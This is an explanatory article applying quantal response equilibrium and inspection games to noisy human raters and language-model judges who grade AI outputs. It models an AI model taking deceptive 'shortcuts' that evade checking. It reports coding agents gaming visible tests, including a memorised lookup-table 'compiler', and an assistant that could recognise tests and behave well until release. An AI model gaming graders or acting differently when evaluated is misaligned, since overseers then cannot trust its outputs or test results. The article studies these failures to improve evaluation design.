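# Quantal response equilibrium as a model of noisy raters and judges of AI systems

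## Background: games, mistakes and the grading of AI outputs

Companies that build AI systems rely on human raters, language models acting as judges, and ordinary checking programs to tell good outputs from bad ones. All of these evaluators get some verdicts wrong. Quantal response equilibrium, a model that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, describes games between players who usually pick the better action but sometimes pick a worse one. Whether this model suits evaluators depends on what kind of mistakes they make and how the AI systems they grade react to those mistakes.

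### A model, a rater and two choices each

Suppose a developer gives a language model a programming task and pays a human rater to grade the result. The model can do the task properly or take a shortcut, producing an output that looks good without the work or honesty the task requires. The rater can check the program carefully or skim it. A rater who checks always reaches the right verdict, and a rater who skims passes every output. The rater earns 4 points for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 point for the effort of checking. The model earns 3 points for proper work. For a shortcut, it earns 5 if the rater passes it, because the output looks more complete than honest work, and 0 if the rater catches it.

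| | Rater checks | Rater skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Model works properly** | model 3, rater 3 | model 3, rater 4 |
| **Model takes a shortcut** | model 0, rater 3 | model 5, rater 0 |

The numbers are invented, but similar behaviour has been reported. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with a set of visible tests, and held back a second set that used the same features in combination. One agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. On the longest tasks, the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was up to 100 percentage points. On skimming, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Another contractor,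 who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to either picking the worst answer on purpose or choosing at random with "zero attention to the results".

In game theory, the model and the rater are called players, and the numbers in the table are their payoffs. A player who does not know what the other will do can compare the expected payoff of each action, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by how likely each one is. If the model takes shortcuts half the time, skimming earns the rater 4 points half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2. Checking always earns 3, so it is the rater's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against what the other player is doing.

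No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the rater always checks, the model does best to work properly. But if the model always works properly, checking is wasted effort and the rater does better to skim. When the rater skims, the shortcut earns the model 5 points and proper work earns it only 3, so the model switches to the shortcut. Checking then becomes worthwhile again.

The players can settle only if each adopts a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. If the rater checks 40% of the time, a shortcut earns the model 5 points in the other 60% of cases, for an expected payoff of 3, the same as proper work. If the model takes shortcuts 25% of the time, skimming earns the rater 4 points in the other 75% of cases, for an expected payoff of 3, the same as checking. Neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.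 Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the same idea in terms of beliefs, saying that each player's expectations about the other match what the other does, so nobody has a reason to learn or change.

Economists and psychologists call this structure the inspection game, in which an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or does not. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people repeatedly played the employee against what they believed was a real employer. The opponent was a program that tracked their choices, responded to them, and added some randomness.

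The randomness in the Nash equilibrium involves no mistakes. Both actions give the rater the same average payoff, so skimming is not an error, yet 15% of all outputs are shortcuts that get through. Standard game theory assumes that players always maximise their payoffs perfectly. Goeree and colleagues object that people do make mistakes, and that in sport, business and politics they also adjust to the mistakes they expect from themselves and others.

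Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a language model can count as a player if it behaves as if it reasoned strategically. They compare this to weeds that evolved to resemble a crop, without any reasoning, because people pulled out the ones they could recognise. Training similarly makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This does not imply that a model in training ever reaches the balanced probabilities of an equilibrium.

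### Where evaluators enter

Human raters shape AI systems mostly through comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of an AI agent's behaviour and indicated which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how highly a person would rate a behaviour, and then trained the agent to earn high predicted ratings. With chatbots, raters compare written answers instead of clips, and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Any error that raters make regularly can end up in the reward model, which then applies it to millions of outputs that no rater sees.

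Many people still do this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of possible replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

However, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that people can't read quickly enough to guide training on long tasks, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In their experiments, a language-model judge decides whether a solution is correct, and that decision is the training reward, but judges used this way turned out to be easy to fool. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the procedure and audit its results instead.

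Designs differ in how they turn a judge's output into a reward. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a judge that receives a question, an answer and one criterion, and replies true or false. The answer earns a fixed reward if the reply is true. Because the judge samples its reply from a probability distribution, the same answer can pass on one occasion and fail on the next. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training models on about 117,000 instructions, using as the reward an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each. Averaging removes the randomness of sampling a single score, but not any general bias the judge has towards one sort of answer.

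When a task has a definite answer, developers can often use a program instead of a rater or judge. The program compares the final answer with a key or runs the submitted code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in such automated grading in *Checking the Checkers* and found that these programs also fail, though often in different ways from judges.

Developers also use evaluators after training, to test a finished model before release and to monitor it afterwards. A wrong verdict at this stage affects what they release, whereas one during training affects what the model becomes. Kovařík and colleagues describe a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if none of them reveals sabotage. The company starts with even odds that the assistant has harmful aims, and assumes that a harmful assistant would sabotage any given task with a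 probability of 1%. If no test reveals sabotage, the odds that the assistant has harmful aims fall to less than 1 in 20,000. A clean record is no longer reassuring if the assistant can recognise a test and behave well until release, because the 1% figure assumes that the assistant does not react to its evaluator.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

An evaluator that passes or fails outputs can make a false accept, by passing a bad output, or a false reject, by failing a good one. Much of the technical literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on flaws in checking programs, measures the false-accept rate as the share of bad outputs that pass and the false-reject rate as the share of good outputs that fail. In the game above, the rater skims 60% of the time, so the false-accept rate is 60%, even though shortcuts that pass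 make up only 15% of all outputs. The false-reject rate is zero because proper work passes whether the rater checks or skims.

Real evaluators make the two errors in very different proportions. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers tend to err when the same answer is written in different forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, but one reward model for mathematics rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, in a test where researchers had created the wrong answers artificially.

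These rates also depend on what counts as a good output. A grader that checks only the final answer will pass a correct result that rests on faulty reasoning. If the developer cares about the reasoning, that pass is a false accept, but a false-accept rate calculated from final answers won't count it.

During training, false rejects withhold reward from good work, while false accepts let some outputs earn high reward without solving the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* therefore ties false accepts more closely to reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose. Repeated scores are enough for this to happen, even if the model never sees the checker's code.

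### The Bradley–Terry rule

A rater who chooses between two answers neither passes nor fails either of them, so comparisons need another description of error. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952. Give each answer a score, r, for its quality. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. When the scores are equal, the rater is as likely to choose one as the other. A lead of 1 point gives the better answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* notes: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

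To train a reward model, developers apply the rule in reverse and look for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates the rule with the binary logit model, which economists have long used for choices between two options. The most common form of quantal response equilibrium applies the same formula to the players in a game.

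Few researchers think the rule literally describes how people judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls it "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and says it is popular because it provides a simple training procedure. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that developers don't need the exact formula, since a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. They keep the weaker assumption that raters become more accurate as the difference in quality grows.

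Even that assumption covers only part of what raters do. The 2017 experiments with film clips also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Half of those random answers would be wrong, so the error rate could never fall below 5%, however obvious the better clip. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that standard methods use one fixed number for how noisy human feedback is and treat every departure from the true scores as random noise, with no room for bias. But a rater may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, an example that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives alongside the effects of time pressure. Collecting more comparisons tends to average out random mistakes, but it does not remove a shared preference for confident answers, which the reward model will learn as if it were quality.

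The rule also leaves out the rater's stakes, meaning how much more they personally gain from a right choice than from a wrong one. The difference r_A − r_B measures only how much better one answer is than the other, which can be unrelated to those stakes. A contractor on fixed pay whose work nobody reviews has almost nothing at stake, even when one answer is excellent and the other dreadful. The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random would be hard to fit into a formula in which accuracy depends only on quality.

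The rule also doesn't include an opponent for the rater. In preference training, the answers compete like teams in a sports league, and the rater only supplies the result. The rater picks one of two fixed texts, and nothing in the formula anticipates or responds to the rater's errors. In practice, though, the answers that raters see next month depend on which answers they preferred this month, and a developer who expects shortcuts can pay raters to check more carefully. Once each side's behaviour depends on the other's, the situation is a game like the one in the table, except that the rater now makes real mistakes. This raises the questions of whether an evaluator's error rate depends on what is at stake, and how a model that learns from the evaluator responds to those errors.

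## How quantal response equilibrium works

The theory grew out of experiments on perception, in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They seldom made mistakes when the difference was large and came close to guessing when it was small. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people perceive each stimulus with random error. In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, suggested that the chance of picking a stimulus is its intensity divided by the total intensity of all the options. If one light is three times as bright as the other, people should pick it 75% of the time.

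Economists replaced intensities with expected payoffs. Goeree and colleagues point out that Luce's ratio then makes no sense when payoffs are negative, and that it changes when every payoff rises by the same amount. With payoffs of 3 and 1, a player picks the better action 75% of the time, but with payoffs of 13 and 11 the figure drops to 54%, even though the better action still earns 2 points more.

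Random error in perceiving payoffs avoids both problems. Suppose action A has an expected payoff of π_A, but the player perceives π_A + ε_A/λ, where ε_A is a random error and λ is the player's precision. The higher the precision, the less the error matters. The player picks whichever action looks best, and so chooses A over B when

ε_B − ε_A < λ(π_A − π_B)

The shape of the error determines the exact choice rule. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Write d for λ(π_A − π_B). If ε_A equals x, the player chooses A whenever ε_B is below x + d, which has a probability of exp(−exp(−x − d)). To average this over all possible values of x, substitute u = exp(−x):

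P(A) = ∫ exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) du, for u from 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This rule, called the logit rule, is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in quality replaced by λ times the difference in payoff. With more than two actions, the probability of each one is exp(λ × its payoff) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the actions.

The mathematics works whatever the source of the noise. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) mention distraction, miscalculation and biased perception, as well as feelings such as envy or altruism that the stated payoffs leave out. Similarly, a rater who passes a poor essay may have misread it, or may have liked it for reasons outside the criteria raters are paid to apply.

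### Two noisy players

In a game, unlike in a comparison of two lights, each player's expected payoffs depend on the other player's choices, which are also noisy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that players choose noisily, know that others do the same, and have correct beliefs about how often others choose each action. In a quantal response equilibrium, the choice probabilities are a fixed point, which means that calculating the expected payoffs from them and applying the noisy choice rule to those payoffs gives the same probabilities back. Compte (2023) recalls that one motivation for the theory was that players may need a lot of experience to learn a best response, or may never learn it.

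A version of matching pennies shows how this changes the predictions. Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right. Row does better on Top–Left and Bottom–Right, and Column does better on the other two combinations.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Row 8, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| **Bottom** | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Top earns Row 1 + 7q on average and Bottom earns 2 − q, so Row is indifferent when q is 12.5%. Left earns Column 2 − p and Right earns 1 + p, so Column is indifferent when p is 50%. These two probabilities are the only Nash equilibrium. The prize of 8 does not affect how often Row plays Top, because Row's probabilities must keep Column indifferent, so they depend only on Column's payoffs. If the 8 were a 2, Row would still play Top half the time,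 and only Column's behaviour would change.

For noisy players with the same precision, the logit rule gives two equations that must hold together:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(8q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

A computer can solve them for any value of λ.

| Precision (λ) | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 82% | 22% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% |
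| Infinite (Nash equilibrium) | 50% | 12.5% |

Row now favours Top because of Column's mistakes. At the Nash probabilities Column is indifferent, and a noisy player who is indifferent picks each action half the time. Whenever Column plays Left more than 12.5% of the time, the chance of winning 8 makes Top the better action for Row. As Row moves towards Top, Column moves towards Right, but noise keeps Column playing Left more than 12.5% of the time. Economists call this an own-payoff effect, because raising a player's payoff from an action makes that player choose it more often.

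The effect was strong when Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play this game once for money, with each point worth 40 cents. Among Row players, 96% chose Top, and among Column players, 16% chose Left. When the 8 was a 2, both groups split about evenly, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. With the 8, the Nash prediction was close for Column but badly wrong for Row.

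Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of the effect for Row, but not its size. If both players have the same precision, no value of λ makes Row play Top more than about 85% of the time. Separate precisions of about 11.4 for Row and 1.8 for Column reproduce the results exactly, but this is very weak evidence for the model because it fits two adjustable numbers to two observations.

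McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted the model to an earlier experiment by Jack Ochs, in which people repeatedly played a similar game. In that game's Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top 50% of the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time. Turocy (2016) recalculated their estimates in *Doing statistical game theory*. Over the first 16 rounds, Row chose Top 52.7% of the time and Column chose Left 36.6% of the time. The best-fitting precision was 1.85, which predicts 61.6% and 38.3%, close for Column but too high for Row. The estimated precision fell to 1.57 in the next 16 rounds and rose to 3.31 in the 16 after that. In the last four rounds, the best fit was the Nash equilibrium. Players may become more precise with practice, but these estimates don't show a steady improvement.

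### Existence, limits and selection

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one quantal response equilibrium. Their proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies because noisy responses are continuous, meaning that a small change in one player's probabilities causes only a small change in the other players' probabilities. Best responses, by contrast, can jump from one action to another.

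Players may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose Row and Column take turns, each responding noisily to the other's last move, with Column starting at 50% Left. At a precision of 1, Row goes to 95% Top, Column to 29% Left, and Row to 79% Top, and the swings shrink until the two reach the equilibrium. At a precision of 2, they never settle, and Row ends up alternating between playing Top almost always and playing it a little under half the time, although the equilibrium is at 82%. Turocy warns against calculating equilibria by repeated responses like these, and recommends starting from a precision of zero and tracing the solution as precision rises.

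At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and every player chooses each action equally often. As λ goes to infinity, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and standard theory often gives no reason to expect one rather than another. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in generic games, meaning those whose payoffs contain no exact coincidences, the logit version selects exactly one Nash equilibrium, which lies at the end of the path of equilibria that starts at λ = 0.

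Suppose two workers each choose high or low effort. Low effort earns 0.6 whatever the other worker does. High effort earns 1.2 if the other also chooses high effort and 0.2 if not. This game has three Nash equilibria: both choose high effort, both choose low effort, or each chooses high effort 40% of the time. Against someone who chooses at random, high effort earns an average of 0.7, slightly more than low effort. As precision (λ) rises from zero, where choices are random, both workers therefore shift towards high effort, which makes high effort more attractive still. At λ = 5, each chooses high effort about 94% of the time. If effort cost more, raising λ from zero could lead both workers to low effort instead.

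In many situations, including most grading, one side moves first and the other responds. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) covers such games. It treats each of a player's decisions as if a separate agent made it, responding noisily to what that agent expects to happen afterwards. Players therefore allow for later mistakes, including their own.

One of McKelvey and Palfrey's examples was the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. Someone who reasons backwards from the last turn should take the money immediately, since the other player would otherwise take it on the next turn. Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of people take it at the first opportunity. Researchers had explained the passing as altruism, but McKelvey and Palfrey found that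 noise could also explain it, since passing is worth the risk if the other player may pass by mistake.

### Why stakes matter under the logit rule

In the logit rule, λ always appears multiplied by a difference in payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by m therefore has the same effect as multiplying the player's precision λ by m, since λ(mπ_A − mπ_B) = (mλ)(π_A − π_B). In the table for matching pennies, the prediction for λ = 2 is also the prediction for players whose precision stays at 1 while all the prizes double.

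A precision therefore also needs a unit of payoff. A λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.01 with payoffs in cents. So McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs of different experiments into 1982 US cents before comparing their estimates.

Under this rule, the error rate of an evaluator with two possible verdicts depends on the stakes. At λ = 1, the error rate is about 2% when the stakes are 4 points and 47.5% when they are 0.1 points. With nothing at stake, it is 50%, even if the decision is easy.

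This prediction follows from the logit rule with a fixed λ, but not from other quantal response rules. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey observe that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but would be common in one about hundreds of dollars. If errors grow in proportion to payoffs, raising the stakes does not change the choice probabilities. Luce's original ratio rule has this property, and so does a version that raises each payoff to a power. The power version fitted one set of experiments better when stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. Choosing a rule for raters and judges requires evidence about how they respond to incentives.

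### Adding a default

Language-model judges do far better than chance even though nobody pays them for correct verdicts. Many human raters on flat pay approve most of what they see unless something prompts them to look harder. The plain logit rule cannot account for either pattern, because it makes behaviour uniformly random when payoffs have no influence.

A more general version gives each action a a default probability, d_a, which is how often the player would choose it if payoffs had no influence. The player picks the probabilities p_a that maximise the expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from the default:

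Σ p_a π_a − (1/λ) Σ p_a log(p_a / d_a)

The second sum is the relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the player follows the default exactly. Dividing by λ makes the penalty for departing from the default larger for imprecise players than for precise ones.

A small increase in p_a changes the total at a rate of π_a − (1/λ)(log(p_a / d_a) + 1). At the maximum this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the player could gain by moving some probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. So log(p_a / d_a) must equal λπ_a plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

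p_a = d_a exp(λπ_a) / Σ d_b exp(λπ_b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. If the default treats every action equally, it cancels out and leaves the ordinary logit rule. Developers often apply the same kind of penalty when they train language models, with the model's earlier behaviour as the default.

With two actions, the odds of choosing one over the other are the default odds multiplied by exp(λ × the payoff difference). Suppose a rater skims 80% of the time by default, and checking would pay 1 point more than skimming. At λ = 1, the odds of checking are 0.25 × 2.72, or 0.68, so the rater checks only about 40% of the time. At this λ, checking is more likely than skimming only if it pays over about 1.4 points more. Under the plain logit rule, the better action is always more likely, but a strong enough default can make the worse action more likely.

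### Can any behaviour refute the theory?

Every adjustable feature makes the theory easier to fit to data. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that without restrictions on the errors, the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any finite game, provided every action has positive probability. There are always errors, averaging zero for each action, that make the pattern a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors on different actions must either be independent or follow the same distribution, so long as they need not do both.

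An example adapted from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's paper shows how easily this can happen. A rater earns 2 points for the right verdict and 1 for the wrong one. The rater sees the value of the right verdict exactly, but overrates the wrong one by 2 points 90% of the time and underrates it by 18 points the other 10%. These errors average zero, but they make the wrong verdict look better 90% of the time. The rater therefore gets nine out of ten verdicts wrong and still counts as a noisy maximiser.

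Haile and colleagues criticized the use of a close fit as evidence for the theory, but they did not conclude that the theory was mistaken. Researchers had often fitted the model to one game at a time and counted a match as support, even though matching the observed result is not evidence for a model that could have matched any result.

In reply, Goeree and colleagues stress that almost all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors. Under this assumption, neither of two actions is more likely to be overrated than the other, so a player must choose each action half the time if their payoffs are equal, and the better one more than half the time if they are not.

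In the matching pennies game above, this rules out most behaviour without any assumption about λ or the exact shape of the errors. Row can't play Top less than half the time, because Column would then favour Left, which would make Top the better action for Row. So Row must play Top more than half the time, and Column must play Left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. Only 19% of possible combinations of p and q meet both conditions. Goeree and Holt observed 96% Top and 16% Left, which meets both. This is modest support for the theory, since the result could easily have fallen outside that range.

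Goeree, Holt and Palfrey also offered a way to avoid describing the errors at all. They define a regular quantal response equilibrium by four axioms about behaviour:

- Interiority: every action has some probability.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses it more often.
- Monotonicity: the player chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones.

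They proved that these axioms are enough to produce the own-payoff effect in matching pennies, without the logit formula. They also proved that the axioms hold even if the errors aren't independent, as long as the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions doesn't change their joint distribution.

Evaluators could easily violate monotonicity. It can fail even without bias if some options are much harder to judge than others. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey consider three actions worth 1, 2 and 3 points, where the player perceives the value of the worst one very noisily and the values of the other two almost exactly. The player hardly ever picks the middle action, because the best one nearly always looks better, but picks the worst one fairly often, because it sometimes looks best. A rater choosing among three answers, one of them long and highly technical, could be in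 the same position.

Habits and biases cause a more basic problem. Interchangeable errors require that choices depend only on the actions' payoffs, not on their names. A rater who leans towards "accept" regardless of the payoffs breaks this requirement, and so does one who overrates confident answers. A default can describe the lean towards "accept", but if the researcher can choose the default freely, the original objection returns, because for any observed probabilities p_a and any λ, setting each d_a proportional to p_a exp(−λπ_a) produces a perfect fit.

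A language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The plain logit rule predicts equal error rates if a right verdict is worth the same in both cases. Adding a default of 62% in favour of accepting, and setting λ times the stakes to 1.16, reproduces the observed rates. This match is not evidence for the model, because two free parameters can fit any two such rates as long as the judge does better than chance. Testing the model requires a second measurement. If the stakes double while the default and λ stay the same, false accepts should fall to about 14% and false rejects to about 6%. Running that test would first require specifying what a language model has at stake.

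Such a test assumes that the evaluator's errors stay the same when the evaluator's own payoffs change, which Haile and colleagues consider a strong assumption. They find it more plausible that a player's errors stay the same when only the other player's payoffs change. A developer could therefore test a human rater by keeping the rater's pay fixed and changing the model's rewards so that shortcuts become more or less common. Even a rater who habitually skims should check more often when checking becomes more worthwhile. This prediction could fail if the new shortcuts also changed the rater's errors, for instance by looking more convincing than the old ones.

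## When a noisy rater decides whether to check

A rater deciding whether to check an output weighs what they give up by checking against the chance of finding something wrong. To see how mistakes in that decision affect the model, we can replace the numbers in the programming game with letters. Let b be what the rater gains by catching a shortcut, and c what they give up by checking. Let g be what the model gains by taking a shortcut instead of working properly, and L what it loses if the rater catches it.

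| | Rater checks | Rater skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Model works properly** | model 0, rater −c | model 0, rater 0 |
| **Model takes a shortcut** | model g − L, rater b − c | model g, rater 0 |

Only the differences in payoff between a player's own actions matter, so the payoffs for proper work and skimming can both be set to zero. L must be larger than g, or the model would take shortcuts even under constant checking, and b must be larger than c, or the rater would never check.

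Write s for the shortcut rate and y for the checking rate. On average, checking earns the rater bs − c more than skimming does, and a shortcut earns the model g − Ly more than proper work does. In the Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so

s = c/b and y = g/L

The programming game had b = 4, c = 1, g = 2 and L = 5, which gives its shortcut rate of 25% and checking rate of 40%.

The penalty L does not appear in the formula for how often the model takes shortcuts. A heavier penalty deters the model at first, but then the rater finds less and checks less, until shortcuts are worth taking again. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) trace this point to the political scientist George Tsebelis in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. Tsebelis used the game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating the chance of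 detection as a fact of nature when an opponent chooses it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that the same logic holds when the inspector is an AI system, in their case an automated auditor trained alongside the model.

The heavier penalty can also increase the share of all outputs that are undetected shortcuts. With b = 4, c = 1 and g = 1, raising L from 4 to 8 leaves shortcuts at 25% but halves checking from 25% to 12.5%, so the undetected share rises from 19% to 22%.

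### Heavier penalties and noisy players

If both players follow the logit rule with precision λ, the equilibrium has to satisfy two equations together:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(g − Ly)))

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(bs − c)))

The table below compares their solution at λ = 1 with the Nash equilibrium, again for b = 4, c = 1 and g = 1. The payoffs and precision are invented, and the percentages come from solving the equations, not from an experiment.

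| | Shortcuts | Checking | Undetected shortcuts, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash, L = 4** | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| **Nash, L = 8** | 25% | 12.5% | 22% |
| **Quantal response, L = 4** | 26% | 51% | 13% |
| **Quantal response, L = 8** | 12% | 37% | 8% |

At the lighter penalty, the two theories predict almost exactly the same rate of shortcuts, but for different reasons. In the Nash equilibrium, the model is indifferent between taking a shortcut and not taking one. In the quantal response equilibrium, the rater checks about half the time because checking and skimming are worth nearly the same. At that rate of checking, a shortcut loses the model about 1 point on average, but the model still takes one by mistake 26% of the time.

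Doubling the penalty roughly doubles the loss from the mistake, so the model makes it less often. The rater responds by checking less, as in the Nash equilibrium, but this only partly offsets the higher penalty. The drop in shortcuts does not depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose shortcuts stayed as common as before, or became more common, after the penalty rose. The rater would then check at least as often as before, so shortcuts would have a lower expected payoff, and a noisy model would take fewer of them. That contradicts the assumption, so shortcuts must become less common.

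The penalty changes how often the model takes shortcuts only because the rater is noisy. A noisy rater's checking responds smoothly to the shortcut rate, while a perfect optimiser's does not. If only the model made mistakes, shortcuts would stay at 25% under either penalty, because at any other rate the rater would always check or always skim. Checking would fall from 52% to 26%.

### A noisy rater and a model that makes no mistakes

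A model in training may get far more practice at this game than any one rater. In the extreme case, the model optimises perfectly against a rater who still makes mistakes.

Such a model takes shortcuts some of the time only if it is indifferent, which requires the rater to check at the rate g/L. Call this rate q. It is the amount of checking that deterrence needs. For the rater's logit rule to produce it, the odds of checking must equal q/(1 − q):

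exp(λ(bs − c)) = q / (1 − q)

Taking logarithms and solving for s gives

s = [c + (1/λ) ln(q / (1 − q))] / b

where λ is now the rater's precision alone. If the formula gives a negative number, the model takes no shortcuts.

A default checking rate of d multiplies the odds of checking by d/(1 − d), so ln(d/(1 − d)) has to come off inside the bracket:

s = [c + (1/λ)(ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(d / (1 − d)))] / b

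The plain logit rule is the case where d is 50%. The shortcut rates below again use b = 4, c = 1 and L = 4. The model's gain g is 1 in the first and third columns, so deterrence requires a 25% checking rate, and 3 in the second, so it requires 75%.

| Rater's precision (λ) | Needs 25% checking, default 50% | Needs 75% checking, default 50% | Needs 25% checking, default 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 52% | 71% |
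| 2 | 11% | 39% | 48% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The first column is surprising, because a more precise rater gets more shortcuts. At λ = 1, a rater who never meets a shortcut still checks 27% of the time by mistake. That is already more than the 25% that deters the model, so the model never takes one. A more precise rater notices that checking turns up nothing and stops wasting the effort, and the shortcuts come back. (Precision has nothing to do with skill at reading code, since every check in this game succeeds.)

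In the second column, the shortcut is more tempting. A rater choosing at random checks only 50% of the time, so getting the rater to check 75% of the time takes a strong reason, and the only one available is that shortcuts are common. A more precise rater responds to a weaker reason, so shortcuts don't have to be as common.

The last column has the same payoffs as the first, but the rater checks only 5% of the time by default, which is probably closer to a rater on flat pay. This rater's mistake is to skim when checking would have the higher payoff, and at λ = 1 the model takes shortcuts 71% of the time.

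In general, noise pulls the rater towards the default rate of checking. If that rate is higher than the rate needed to deter shortcuts, noise reduces shortcuts, and a more precise rater gets more of them. If it is lower, the effect reverses, and if the two rates are equal, precision makes no difference. A developer who knew only that raters were noisy could not tell whether making them more responsive to incentives would help or hurt.

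Heavier penalties reduce shortcuts whichever case applies, because less checking is then needed to deter them. With the inattentive rater at λ = 1, doubling L to 8 cuts shortcuts from 71% to 50%. At L = 20, the checking needed falls to 5%, the same as the rater's default, and shortcuts fall to 25%. The model stops taking shortcuts once L reaches about 53, because the 1.9% checking rate of a rater who finds nothing is then enough to deter it. A developer may be unable to impose losses 53 times the gain, but smaller increases in the penalty can also help make up for inattention, as long as the rater still does some checking.

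### Several raters and one output

Adding a second rater may not make up for a noisy one, because if one check is enough, each rater would prefer that somebody else did it. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, everyone gains 0.8 if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses 0.2.

In the Nash equilibrium, each person volunteers so much less often as the group grows that the chance that nobody volunteers rises. With these payoffs, it is 12.5% in a group of three and 22% in a group of twelve. In the laboratory, however, cases without a volunteer became steadily rarer as groups grew from three people to twelve.

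Quantal response equilibrium can explain this. At the precision that fits the experiment, a person volunteers about 10% of the time even when volunteering is almost certainly a waste, so in a very large group somebody nearly always does. The same would hold for raters, but the 10% floor comes from a choice rule that treats neither option as the default. Raters who skim by habit would have a lower floor, and it would take many more of them to get the same chance that somebody checks.

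### Laboratory tests of the penalty effect

Some field studies find that harsher punishment reduces crime and others find no effect, but such studies can seldom observe how often the police would have checked. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the effect of the penalty directly by having 196 people play an inspection game for money at the University of Leipzig.

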